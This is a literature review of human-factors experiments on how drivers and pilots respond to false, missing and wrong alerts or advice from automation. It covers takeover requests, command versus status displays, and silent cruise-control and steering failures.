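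People also react to errors in different ways. In what appears to be the same experiment, Avetisyan and colleagues sorted 70 students into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to rise; 23 "oscillators", whose trust swung with their latest experience; and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust fell or stayed low. The oscillators started with the highest trust. The sorting took into account which kinds of error the students had encountered, so it does not show how much of the difference was due to personality.

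*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, by Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), also found that missing alerts lowered trust. Nineteen students each took 16 short drives in an automated car and adjusted their trust rating on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.51 when all four alerts in a drive sounded and 3.18 when all four were missing. With one false alert added, it averaged 3.44 if that alert came late in the drive and 3.29 if it came early, neither significantly lower than in the error-free drives. The comparison is uneven because it sets one false alert against four missing ones. Within ten seconds of a false alert, trust fell in 38 drives and rose in 28. The researchers also recorded pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance, but based their comparison of the alerts on the trust ratings.

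*Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that a University of Michigan team planned to run with 80 participants, but reports no results. Participants would supervise an automated car while searching a screen for a letter Q among many Os. They would gain a point for each Q and lose five whenever the emergency brake had to activate. Four groups of 20 would experience no errors, false alerts only, misses only, or both. The team planned to measure trust, search performance and the share of time drivers spent looking at the road.

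Zhao and colleagues predicted that misses would reduce both trust and search performance more than false alerts would. They cite an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues in which false alerts impaired driving and misses impaired the secondary task. A lower score on the secondary task can be a good sign here, since drivers who expect misses have to watch the road more. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Chancey and colleagues in which false alerts damaged trust more than misses did, the opposite of the result in the two driving studies with trust ratings.

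Drivers can trust a system less without changing what they do. In Lees and Lee's study, drivers rated the system with false alerts lowest, but when distracted they still reacted sooner with it than with no system. A driver can also report high trust and keep watching the road. The ratings from the takeover experiments therefore show which errors people resent, but not whether a driver will brake for the next hazard.

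### Both errors in the same drivers

None of these driving experiments reported both induced omissions and induced commissions for the same people. Lees and Lee, like Cummings and colleagues, counted reactions to false alerts but included no missing ones. Mahr and colleagues gave their drivers both, but reported reactions only to the missing alerts. Researchers studying electronic prescribing have measured both errors in the same medical students, using computer alerts that were sometimes false and sometimes missing.

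To set an alert threshold, designers need to compare the probability of a crash after a false alert with the probability after a missed one, measured in the same drivers using the same system. At present they would have to combine a 39% rate of wrong reactions from one simulator experiment with a 70% failure rate from another that had different drivers, hazards and alerts.

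## Experiments comparing hazard information with advice

Most of the messages in those experiments were alerts. A recommendation or request leaves the driver less to work out, which should save time when the advice is right. But a driver who follows wrong advice may steer into an occupied lane, whereas a false alert might only make the driver look up unnecessarily.

### Status and command displays

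The most direct comparison of hazard information with advice comes from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, gave pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice in flight. Ice can build up on the wing or on the tailplane, the small wing at the rear, and the stalls they can cause require roughly opposite control inputs. The aid was a "smart icing system", a type that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing at the time. Such a system uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring how ice affects its performance and control.

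Sarter and Schroeder tested aids for handling in-flight icing with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a *status display*, which identified the icing condition but, much like an alert, left the response to the pilot. The other nine had a *command display*, which also recommended a response. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

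Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. With inaccurate information, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the pilots mainly made errors of commission induced by the aid, following it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

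Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A simple calculation shows when that is right. If both displays are right in a share *q* of cases, the command display is better overall when

*q* × gain > (1 − *q*) × loss

The gain from a command display is how much more often people respond correctly to it than to a status display when the message is right. The loss is how much less often they do so when the message is wrong. In a hypothetical example, pilots respond correctly to 95% of right commands and 90% of right status messages, but to only 30% of wrong commands and 50% of wrong status messages. The gain is then 5 percentage points and the loss is 20, so the command display is better only if more than 80% of messages are right. If the gain were 1 point, that threshold would rise to about 95%. With no gain, the command display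 could never be better, and would be as good only if every message were right. The case for status displays therefore depends as much on the size of the gain as on the size of the loss.

The formula also favors advice, because it uses the same error rate for both displays. Advice requires one more step than hazard information, and that step can fail even when the system has identified the hazard correctly.

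The study had only nine pilots per group, but Manzey and colleagues describe similar results from Rovira and colleagues, who studied command-and-control decisions. When the decision aid was wrong, accuracy fell most if the aid had given one specific recommendation.

In Manzey's own experiment, by contrast, more automated aids did not make automation bias stronger. His team had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, one group diagnosed the fault unaided. A second group had an aid that named the fault, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student approved. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with each of them.

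The difference may have arisen because the students had less left to decide than the pilots. The students picked a repair order from a menu, and the diagnosis almost determined which one they picked. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis would order the wrong repair with or without further advice. The pilots with a status display still had to choose how to fly the aircraft, which may have given some of them a reason to reconsider.

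In two earlier experiments by Manzey and other colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked all the readings that could have exposed the error. The students in 2012 had two further tasks to do at the same time, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, reports that this is when people become complacent about automation. Manzey and his colleagues also found signs that some people looked at contradictory readings but discounted them, and that others looked without taking them in. A driver who glances in the mirror could likewise discount what it shows or fail to take it in.

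One way to limit the harm is to show how far the aid can be trusted at each moment. *Supporting trust calibration* describes an experiment with another icing aid, in which two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continuous updates of the system's confidence in its own performance. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. A car could similarly show its confidence in a proposed lane change, but this would help only with errors for which the system reports lower confidence.

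### Marking the hazard, the path or the direction

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, compared hazard information with advice for drivers taking back control from a Level 3 car. Twenty-five people with a mean age of 26 played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a motorway at 110 km/h. The car approached a vehicle travelling at 58 km/h from behind. Twelve seconds before they would have collided, the seat vibrated to signal that the driver should take over.

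At the same moment, a group of cars was approaching in the left lane at 150 km/h. In half of the events, the group was about 165 metres behind and would take about 15 seconds to arrive, so the driver could pull out ahead of it. In the other half, it was about 50 metres behind, and the driver had to brake and let it pass. Each participant made six takeovers with each of four displays. Three of the displays were projected onto the view of the road. Participants rated each display's usefulness from −2 to +2.

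| Display | When the driver could pull out | When the driver had to brake | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | No picture | No picture | 0.66 |
| Sphere | Blue sphere over the slow vehicle | The same sphere | 0.33 |
| Carpet | Wide green strip in the left lane | Narrow red barrier along the lane marking | 1.08 |
| Arrow | Green arrow pointing left | Red arrow pointing backwards | 1.16 |

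The pictures did not significantly change how soon drivers looked up or put their hands on the wheel. But when drivers had to brake, they pulled out in front of the approaching cars less often with the carpet or the arrow than with the sphere or the vibration alone. Across all displays, drivers responded correctly in 81.3% of the braking events and 95.7% of the lane-change events.

When the next lane was free, drivers braked needlessly more often with the sphere than with no picture, and they missed more chances to pull out. Eriksson and his colleagues suggest that drivers did not understand the sphere or took it as a sign of danger. If so, a correct alert led some drivers to act wrongly, because it marked a vehicle they could already see and gave no information about the next lane.

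The carpet contained no instruction, yet it improved drivers' choices much as the arrow did. The arrow's main advantage was faster responses. Drivers braked harder and sooner with it than with the carpet, and pulled out sooner than with the vibration or the sphere. But the carpet was close to advice, because a red barrier beside a slow vehicle leaves the driver only one sensible action. As with Manzey's diagnoses, information that settles the decision works much like a recommendation, and would probably mislead drivers in a similar way when it was wrong.

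The displays were always right, and the participants had read beforehand that the automation would function perfectly. Some still pulled out when the display showed that they should not. Eriksson and his colleagues propose testing more authoritative displays, for example with speech, to make drivers comply. Using such displays would be risky if they could be wrong, because drivers would also be more likely to follow wrong advice.

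Drivers' head positions give some idea of how they might respond to a wrong arrow. In the braking events, about 70 metres after the request, or a little over two seconds, drivers turned their heads away from the road ahead less with the arrow than with the vibration alone. They may have felt less need to check the left lane, or they may have been looking at the arrow, which appeared in the middle of their own lane. Either would make it harder for them to notice that an arrow was wrong.

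### Proposals to change lanes

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, studied a situation that was not urgent. Their 40 drivers, aged 22 to 69, rode in a simulated Level 3 car that slowed from 60 km/h to 20 km/h behind congested traffic, while cars in the next lane kept moving at 60 km/h. The car could safely stay in its lane, so overtaking was optional. Each driver tried four designs, which correspond roughly to levels 3 to 6 on Sheridan's scale.

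| Message from the car | Lane changes by the driver | Lane changes by the car | Stayed in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is slow traffic ahead | 34 | Not available | 6 |
| The driver should take over and overtake | 37 | Not available | 3 |
| The car will overtake if the driver approves | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| The car will overtake in six seconds unless the driver cancels | 9 | 25 | 6 |

Advice hardly changed whether drivers overtook. 34 drivers overtook when told only about the slow traffic, and 37 did when the car recommended it. But they started the manoeuvre significantly sooner with the recommendation. The advice saved decision time, though in slow traffic this was a convenience and had little to do with safety.

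The car changed lanes less often when it could do so without the driver's approval than when it needed approval. Fifteen drivers pressed the button to cancel a lane change, and nine of them then overtook manually. Drivers complained that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel while faster vehicles were passing in the next lane. They trusted this design less than the two that only informed or advised them.

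All the drivers who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds. Of the 36 drivers who approved the car's proposal, 11 (31%) pressed the button without checking the mirror, and 6 of the 25 (24%) whose car overtook by default did not check it. These shares are too close to show that one design is safer. But the 11 presses without a mirror check show that a press is weak evidence that the driver has checked the lane, which bears on the dispute over whether UNECE should keep the confirming button press. Habit is unlikely to explain these presses, because each driver had only one test drive with the design.

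Muslim and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or acceptance between a design that asked drivers to approve a lane change and one that required them to veto it. They nevertheless argue that drivers preferred approving because they could first confirm that the next lane was safe, but nearly a third of the drivers who approved had not checked the lane first.

The mean time gap to the vehicle in the next lane was 1.12 seconds when the system had only informed drivers of the traffic, but 0.47 seconds with the approval design. Muslim and colleagues regard gaps under one second as potentially critical. Nobody crashed, and the experiment included no unsafe proposals. Even a proposal that counts as correct may therefore put the car closer to other vehicles than the driver would have chosen.

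### Saying what the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

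"Obstacle ahead" is an alert that identifies something the driver may have missed, while "The car is braking" describes something the driver is about to feel anyway. This result adds to the idea that surprise made drivers dislike the steering block at Tsukuba. The car may need to tell drivers about the vehicle in the next lane as well as announce that it is about to block the steering.

*An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wright and colleagues compared three spoken messages for drivers of an automated car. The first named the place ("crosswalk ahead"), the second added a request to monitor ("crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians"), and the third was only a request to take over. Drivers were more likely to avoid a crash with the first message than with either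 of the others.

The second message did worse than the first, even though it contains the first. The extra words take time to hear, and they may also have narrowed drivers' search to pedestrians when something else mattered. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that adding an instruction does not always improve a hazard message.

An unnecessary request to monitor makes the driver glance at the road, whereas an unnecessary request to take over moves control of steering and speed from a system that was working adequately to a person who may not be ready. Muslim and colleagues recognise this difference by separating a "request to engage", for seeking the driver's attention or a decision in non-critical traffic, from a "request to intervene", which they reserve for hazards and system limits. Regulation 171 makes a similar distinction between an eyes-on request and a direct control alert.

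The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2023) found only a small benefit from specific instructions. Fifty-four drivers aged 18 to 40 took control in four scenarios, ranging from no automation to Level 3. One group saw the words "Takeover control" on the instrument panel and heard a beep about five seconds later. The other group saw a red text box with a pictogram and immediately heard a spoken instruction suited to the scenario, such as to use the brake pedal to disengage adaptive cruise control.

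Drivers given the specific instructions responded slightly sooner at every level of automation, but the differences were not statistically significant. They handled the takeover more smoothly at Level 1, where the system controls either steering or speed but not both. At Level 3, they looked away from the road less often. Trust and usability ratings were the same for both groups. The second design gave more specific messages and also played the sound sooner, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Even with both changes, response times differed little, which suggests that the advice itself did not speed drivers up much.

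This fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that pictures do not change how fast drivers first react. Matsuo and colleagues cite two further comparisons in which adding speech to a beep made drivers like the message better but did not change their response time. The wording of a message seems to matter only after the driver has looked up.

### Explaining why the car asked for help

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increase trust in an autonomous car only if they come before the car acts (DBusiness, *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*). In a study reviewed by Matsuo and his co-authors, Körber and colleagues gave an explanation 14 seconds after each takeover request. The explanations did not change drivers' trust or acceptance. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, but Körber's team did not check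 whether they did.

Matsuo and his colleagues tested whether a better understanding of the automation's limits protects drivers when a takeover request fails to appear. They simulated a Level 3 car that could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. All 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, read a manual stating these limits and then drove in three groups of 15. One group heard only "Take over!" at each limit. The second also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" The third heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, an explanation of why that condition was a problem, including the exact limit.

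The explanation lasted ten seconds, the same as the interval between the request and the limit, so it would have been useless during the takeover. Even naming the cause lengthened the request from two seconds to four, and at 80 km/h the car travelled 44 metres in those extra two seconds.

Participants faced 13 situations with fog, curves or both. In some, thin fog or a slight curve looked like a problem but was within the system's limits. Participants then reached a sharp curve in clear weather and got no request to take over. The automation switched off at the curve, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, participants answered 13 questions about what the car could handle.

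| Group | Median score out of 13 | Control in the final curve |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | Most did not take over before the automation switched off |
| Request with cause | 12 | Most did not take over before the automation switched off |
| Request with cause and later explanation | 13 | Most took over before the automation switched off |

Participants given the full explanation took over significantly earlier than those given only the request, and they had the fewest collisions. They also took over earlier than the group that heard only the cause, but this difference was not quite significant. Hearing only the cause raised test scores but did not lead participants to take over significantly earlier. Workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups.

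Here a message given after one event helped drivers cope with a later silent failure, but the test conditions favoured the message. The participants had no other task during the automated driving, a road sign showed the curvature ahead, and they had met an equally sharp curve no more than an hour or two earlier. The car had also been able to detect and explain this limit before, and it could not teach drivers in this way about a limit that it never detects.

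### Cues that point left or right

A vibration on the left side of the seat could mean either that there is danger on the left or that the driver should steer left. These meanings call for opposite actions, so a driver who misreads a correct message can make an error of commission. A picture or a spoken word can make clear which meaning applies, but a vibration carries little detail. Eriksson and colleagues therefore favour sound and vibration for attracting attention, and pictures or speech for conveying meaning.

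Designers have used directional cues both to indicate a hazard and to recommend a direction. The rumble that Cummings and colleagues tested came from the side of the danger. A display by Ou and colleagues, described in Matsuo's review, also points to whatever triggered the takeover request. Borojeni and colleagues built a steering wheel whose grip moved under the driver's palms to hint at the recommended direction. This cue reassured drivers about a decision but did not help them make it.

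If a car used a left-hand rumble to warn of drifting left and a left-hand cue to advise steering left, the driver would have to steer away from the first signal and towards the second. As with the separate warning sounds, a simulator test might not reveal this problem if drivers practised just before it.

Physical guidance avoids the ambiguity. In a design by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, also covered in Matsuo's review, a force on the steering wheel helps the driver steer away from obstacles during a takeover. But if the system chooses the wrong direction, the driver has to notice the mistake and steer against the force.

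### Wrong advice at the wheel

None of these driving experiments made Sarter and Schroeder's central comparison, between wrong information and wrong advice. Eriksson, Muslim and the AAA Foundation tested proposals and instructions that suited the traffic. Matsuo's team withheld a request but did not give a wrong one. The results show how drivers benefit from correct advice, but they provide only weak evidence about the harm wrong advice would do.

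The aviation result might not fully apply to cars, because checking advice by looking at the road is often easier than working out where the ice is from how an aircraft feels. However, advice is most useful when drivers have almost no time to decide, which also leaves them almost no time to check it. Eriksson's drivers had 12 seconds, which was enough to check the advice and decide. With only three seconds, a correct arrow might prevent more crashes than it would with 12, but an incorrect one might also cause more.

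The harm from wrong advice also depends on the action it recommends. A needless suggestion to slow down gently delays the driver by a few seconds in most traffic, whereas a wrong suggestion to change lanes can cause a collision. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (Damerow, Puphal and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that, at junctions where buildings block the view, assumes a car may be approaching out of sight. It compares the risks of slowing down, keeping speed and accelerating, and can suggest the safest. The driver cannot see whether the hidden car exists. Advice to slow down is still reasonable there because it causes little delay if the road turns out to be empty, but advice to accelerate would need much stronger evidence.

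Eriksson and his colleagues identify a missing experiment, which would test a display that fails to appear when it should or gives incorrect advice, such as an instruction to change lanes while other vehicles occupy the next lane. To separate the effect of advice from the effect of a bad sensor, one group would need to receive the wrong advice and a second group would need to see the same mistake as hazard information, such as a green carpet over an occupied lane. A third group would need to drive without a display to show whether a wrong message is worse than none. The experimenters should also record where drivers look and vary the time available. Drivers have followed wrong navigation directions into accidents, but those cases cannot show how often other drivers noticed a similar mistake in time.

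Such a test should include advice with and without a reason. A driver who is told "Obstacle ahead, steer left" rather than just "Steer left" can check whether there is an obstacle. A reason could therefore help the driver notice that advice is wrong, or it could make wrong advice more convincing. This matters most for a spoken assistant built on a language model, which could produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one.

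## Experiments on drivers stepping in when the assistance errs

A driver who receives wrong advice still controls the car and can ignore the advice. When the assistance itself fails to brake or steers the wrong way, the driver has to take back control. If the system fails to act (an omission), the car carries on, so the driver must notice that the system has not responded, decide that it will not, and then brake or steer. If the system acts wrongly (a commission), the driver feels an unwanted movement and must cancel or counteract it without overcorrecting.

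### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

Three experiments on the AstaZero test track in Sweden put 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, in the first of these situations. Each spent half an hour in a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead almost perfectly, at about 70 km/h. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the driver's car would reach it. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle briefly across a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

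In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. One driver steered before the automatic braking began. During the half hour, 11 drivers took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. It did remind drivers to watch the road whenever they looked away too much, and reminded some to hold the wheel. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed.

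| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour class | Watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Half-hour class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The class had explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a video had shown a driver dealing with such an object. In the last group, seven of the nine drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel. The reminders did improve where drivers looked. In the last experiment, a reminder with a sound came after a single glance away of 3.4 seconds, sooner than the five seconds that Regulation 171 allows before an eyes-on request.

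The researchers attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash. Of the 16 who crashed after attending the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they had to act. However, drivers gave these answers after the event, and people who have just failed to brake may explain it by saying they trusted the car.

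The researchers report that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle, but 38% of those who crashed in the last experiment had looked away from the road at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Inattention therefore probably contributed to some of the crashes. Some drivers said that hitting a target on a test track would probably not have been dangerous.

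Waiting to see whether the car will act leaves the driver less time to act. In the first experiment, the automatic braking began two seconds before the collision point, about 39 metres away. A driver braking as hard as a dry road allows (about 8 m/s²) needs about 24 metres to stop. A driver who waits for the automatic braking therefore has 0.8 seconds to realise that the car is not braking and press the pedal. After that, only steering can avoid the obstacle completely.

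None of the 106 drivers drove by hand, so the experiments do not show how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews two relevant studies. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. Louw and colleagues found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed further from the lane.

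Experiencing one failure did not always prepare drivers for the next. In the second Volvo experiment, five of the 16 drivers crashed when they met the rubbish bag, although all 16 had experienced an unwanted drift into the next lane a quarter of an hour earlier. Mahr's drivers did better at their second missing alert, but it came soon after the first and called for the same kind of response. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* found that drivers understood their cruise control more accurately after it had failed but trusted it as much as before, which suggests a reason why the lesson may not last.

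### No braking and weak braking

Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, compared omissions with commissions in a simulator with a moving base. Their 48 drivers followed another vehicle at up to 110 km/h with adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of two seconds. Each driver experienced two of four failures:

| Failure | What happened | Time to a collision if the driver did nothing |
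|---|---|---|
| No braking | The vehicle ahead braked to a stop and the cruise control did not slow down | Just over 5 s |
| Partial braking | The vehicle ahead braked to a stop and the cruise control braked too weakly | 8 to 9 s |
| Unwanted acceleration | The car sped up gently towards the vehicle ahead | 10 s |
| Speed limit ignored | The car followed the vehicle ahead up to 150 km/h | No collision |

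Partial braking gave drivers at least 50% more time than no braking, yet 43% of drivers crashed with partial braking and only 14% with none. With an average of 24 drivers per failure, the difference is roughly seven people, so chance may account for part of it. A plausible reason for the higher crash rate is that a slowing car gives the driver evidence that the system is working. Before each failure, the drivers had also completed a drive in which the cruise control handled the same hard braking correctly.

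The view through the windscreen may have misled them too. Safe-D (2021), a US university research centre, reports that models based on *visual looming* predicted drivers' responses to silent failures better than models with a fixed reaction time. Looming is the growth of an object's image as the driver approaches it. For an object of width *w* at distance *d*, with a closing speed *v*, the image expands at a rate of about

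*w* × *v* / *d*²

At a given closing speed, halving the distance to an obstacle quadruples the rate at which its image expands, so the obstacle seems to grow slowly for a long time and then very fast. The timings in Nilsson's experiment imply that three seconds after the vehicle ahead began to brake, its image was expanding three to four times as fast when the assistance did not brake as when it braked partially, so partial braking gave the driver a weaker signal of the failure.

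Weak braking still helps drivers who fail to respond. The same timings imply a closing speed at impact of nearly 80 km/h with no braking, but roughly 30 to 50 km/h with partial braking. Nilsson and colleagues describe a trade-off between leaving a faulty system on, which can reduce the speed of a crash, and switching it off, which removes any doubt about who is braking. A clear message that the system has only partly worked would ease this trade-off, but the car can display that message only if it detects the fault.

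Experiments differ on whether partial failures are worse than complete ones. In Strand and Nilsson, *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, 36 drivers in a moving-base simulator coped worse with complete braking failures than with partial ones. Their performance also fell as the level of automation rose. The conflicting results on partial and complete failures could both hold if a complete failure leaves drivers a smaller margin but makes them more likely to respond.

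Earlier simulator experiments that Nilsson and colleagues review give an even wider range of results:

| Error of the cruise control | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Did not react to a stationary queue | 5 of 10 |
| Did not detect the vehicle ahead in rain | 1 of 16 |
| Braked at its normal limit of 0.28 g, which was too weak | 0 of 16 |
| Did not brake at all | 30% |
| Accelerated when it should not have | 33% |

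The drivers who met the stationary queue knew beforehand that the cruise control ignored such queues, but half of them still crashed. As with the class at AstaZero, a correct explanation was not enough for them to recognise the situation when it came. The shares for no braking and unwanted acceleration are almost the same, so these figures are no evidence that drivers handle one kind of error better than the other.

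When drivers in Nilsson's experiment avoided a crash, they tended to change lanes rather than brake. By contrast, *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2015) notes that most drivers brake even when swerving would be better. Drivers with cruise control may regard speed as the system's job and steering as their own. In the simulator, touching the brake pedal switched off the cruise control and ended the fault, but steering did not. A driver who changed lanes to escape an unwanted acceleration was still in an accelerating car, with faster traffic coming up from behind about every two minutes.

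### Displays for failures without a message

A car that has missed a hazard can still show the driver what it has detected, leaving the driver to spot what is missing. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. One display drew coloured boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs the system had recognised. Another drew a green line along the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin. A third combined the two, and a fourth group of drivers had no display.

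Each driver met six hazards that the system missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In that case, the box display showed no box around the pedestrian, and the path display showed the green line running straight through the pedestrian. The car gave no alert or request during any of the six hazards, and the driver had about ten seconds from the first visible clue to the collision.

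Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the displays raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. The boxes alone raised these ratings more than the boxes and path together, which may have been too much to take in.

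The indirect effect is weak evidence that the displays help. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, and a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to report having noticed them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. All the drivers had also practised on one silent failure beforehand, so they knew that a box could be missing or a line badly placed. Ordinary drivers might take a screen full of correct boxes as proof that the system detects everything.

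The effect on trust is more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system 16 points more than those with no display, and those with both displays trusted it 21 points more, on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. They gave these ratings straight after failures in which the path had led towards the hazard. A display that raises trust while the system is failing could encourage the same expectation that made the Volvo drivers wait.

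Road conditions affected takeovers more than the display did. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when they could see the hazard itself than when they had to infer it from a clue such as a parked car, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers were more vigilant at night, but they measured lower awareness and fewer successful takeovers in the dark.

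### Unwanted steering on a public road

If a car steers out of its lane, the driver can see and feel the error at once. Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested how drivers respond to such errors in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. An independent institute ran the drives on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. Of the 20 drivers, 8 used partial automation several times a month and 12 had never used it.

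The researchers turned off the hand detection in a production car whose lane keeping normally requires hands on the wheel, so that it behaved like a hands-free system. A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder. The drivers travelled at about 105 to 113 km/h and experienced two drifts, the first with an urgent sound and picture telling them to take over and the second, two sections later, with no message.

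The 18 drivers with usable video took between 417 and 1,435 milliseconds from the start of the sideways movement to get their hands on the wheel and begin steering. At these speeds, a car travels more than 40 metres during the slowest response. Drivers reacted significantly faster with the warning than without it, and experience with partial automation made no significant difference.

All the drivers steered back into the lane, nobody swerved out of control, and the safety driver never had to act before the driver did. But several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and some drivers' strong reactions contributed to the safety driver's decision to steady the car. Drivers could also override the test car's lane keeping with light steering, using a force well below the legal maximum for overriding such a system.

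The warned drift always came first, which complicates the comparison. Practice should have made drivers faster at the second, silent drift, but they were slower, so practice cannot explain the advantage of the warning. However, the first drift may also have taught drivers to expect a message, in which case they were slower at the second partly because they relied on a warning that never came.

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear, so the study did not test how a driver looking at a phone would respond. Even if all 20 participants kept control, a result from so small a sample is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one driver in seven.

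In interviews afterwards, some of the 18 drivers described the system wrongly:

| Mistaken belief | Regular users (7) | New users (11) |
|---|---|---|
| The system, not the driver, is responsible for driving | 1 | 7 |
| The driver need not monitor permanently | 2 | 2 |
| The system always gives an early warning when the driver has to intervene | 1 | 3 |

The last belief is pure reliance, and the silent drift had just contradicted it. Witt and colleagues suggest that experience corrects such beliefs, since only one regular user held the system responsible. The groups are too small to establish this, and people who understand a system well may be more likely to become regular users.

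Drivers who held the system responsible grabbed the wheel as quickly as the rest. Witt and colleagues conclude that drivers react instinctively to an immediate threat, whatever they believe about responsibility. In their follow-up study, drivers reacted significantly faster when the car drifted towards a nearby object.

The drift at AstaZero limits this conclusion. Six of 16 drivers did nothing while the car moved into the next lane, where it stayed for 8 to 18 seconds before steering back. The track was empty, so the drift endangered nobody, and a driver could easily have thought it was deliberate. On the Arizona motorway, the car was heading for a shoulder with a concrete wall or crash barrier beyond it. Drivers seem to respond quickly to an unwanted movement when it is plainly dangerous, but during a slow drift towards an empty lane, as with an omission, they have to judge whether the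 system is working properly.

### Errors a driver can foresee

*Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020) distinguishes two causes of failure. A *system-limit failure* occurs in conditions that designers know the system cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, so a driver who knows the limits can anticipate it. A *system-malfunction failure* comes from an unforeseen fault, without such cues. Eighteen drivers experienced both in a simulator while using partial automation, with another task to do.

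In the laboratory's simulator drives, described in *Automated Vehicles* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2020), the car veered into a right-turn lane at the system limit and off the road at the malfunction. Drivers put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner and took over 0.51 seconds sooner at the limit than at the malfunction. They had also looked more at the road and less at the other task before the limit. Both events are errors of commission, so the comparison concerns how predictable an error is and cannot show whether a missing action is harder to handle than a wrong one. The slower response to the malfunction is more striking because leaving the road is more dangerous than veering into a turn lane.

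A takeover request helped drivers both when the assistance malfunctioned and when it reached a known limit. In a simulator study with 19 drivers, DeGuzman, Kanaan and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.81 seconds sooner on drives with the request than on drives without it. The request increased the time they spent looking at the road only before malfunctions, because at a known limit the road itself had already prompted them to look. However, a request before a malfunction is somewhat artificial, because a car that could predict the fault could usually avoid it.

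Drivers who know when the automation will fail do not always take over faster. DeGuzman and Donmez cite an experiment by Dogan and colleagues, who told drivers that the cruise control would fail above 50 km/h. It failed at that speed in one condition and unexpectedly at 30 km/h in another. Drivers checked the speedometer more as they approached 50 km/h, but they took over no faster than when the failure was unexpected.

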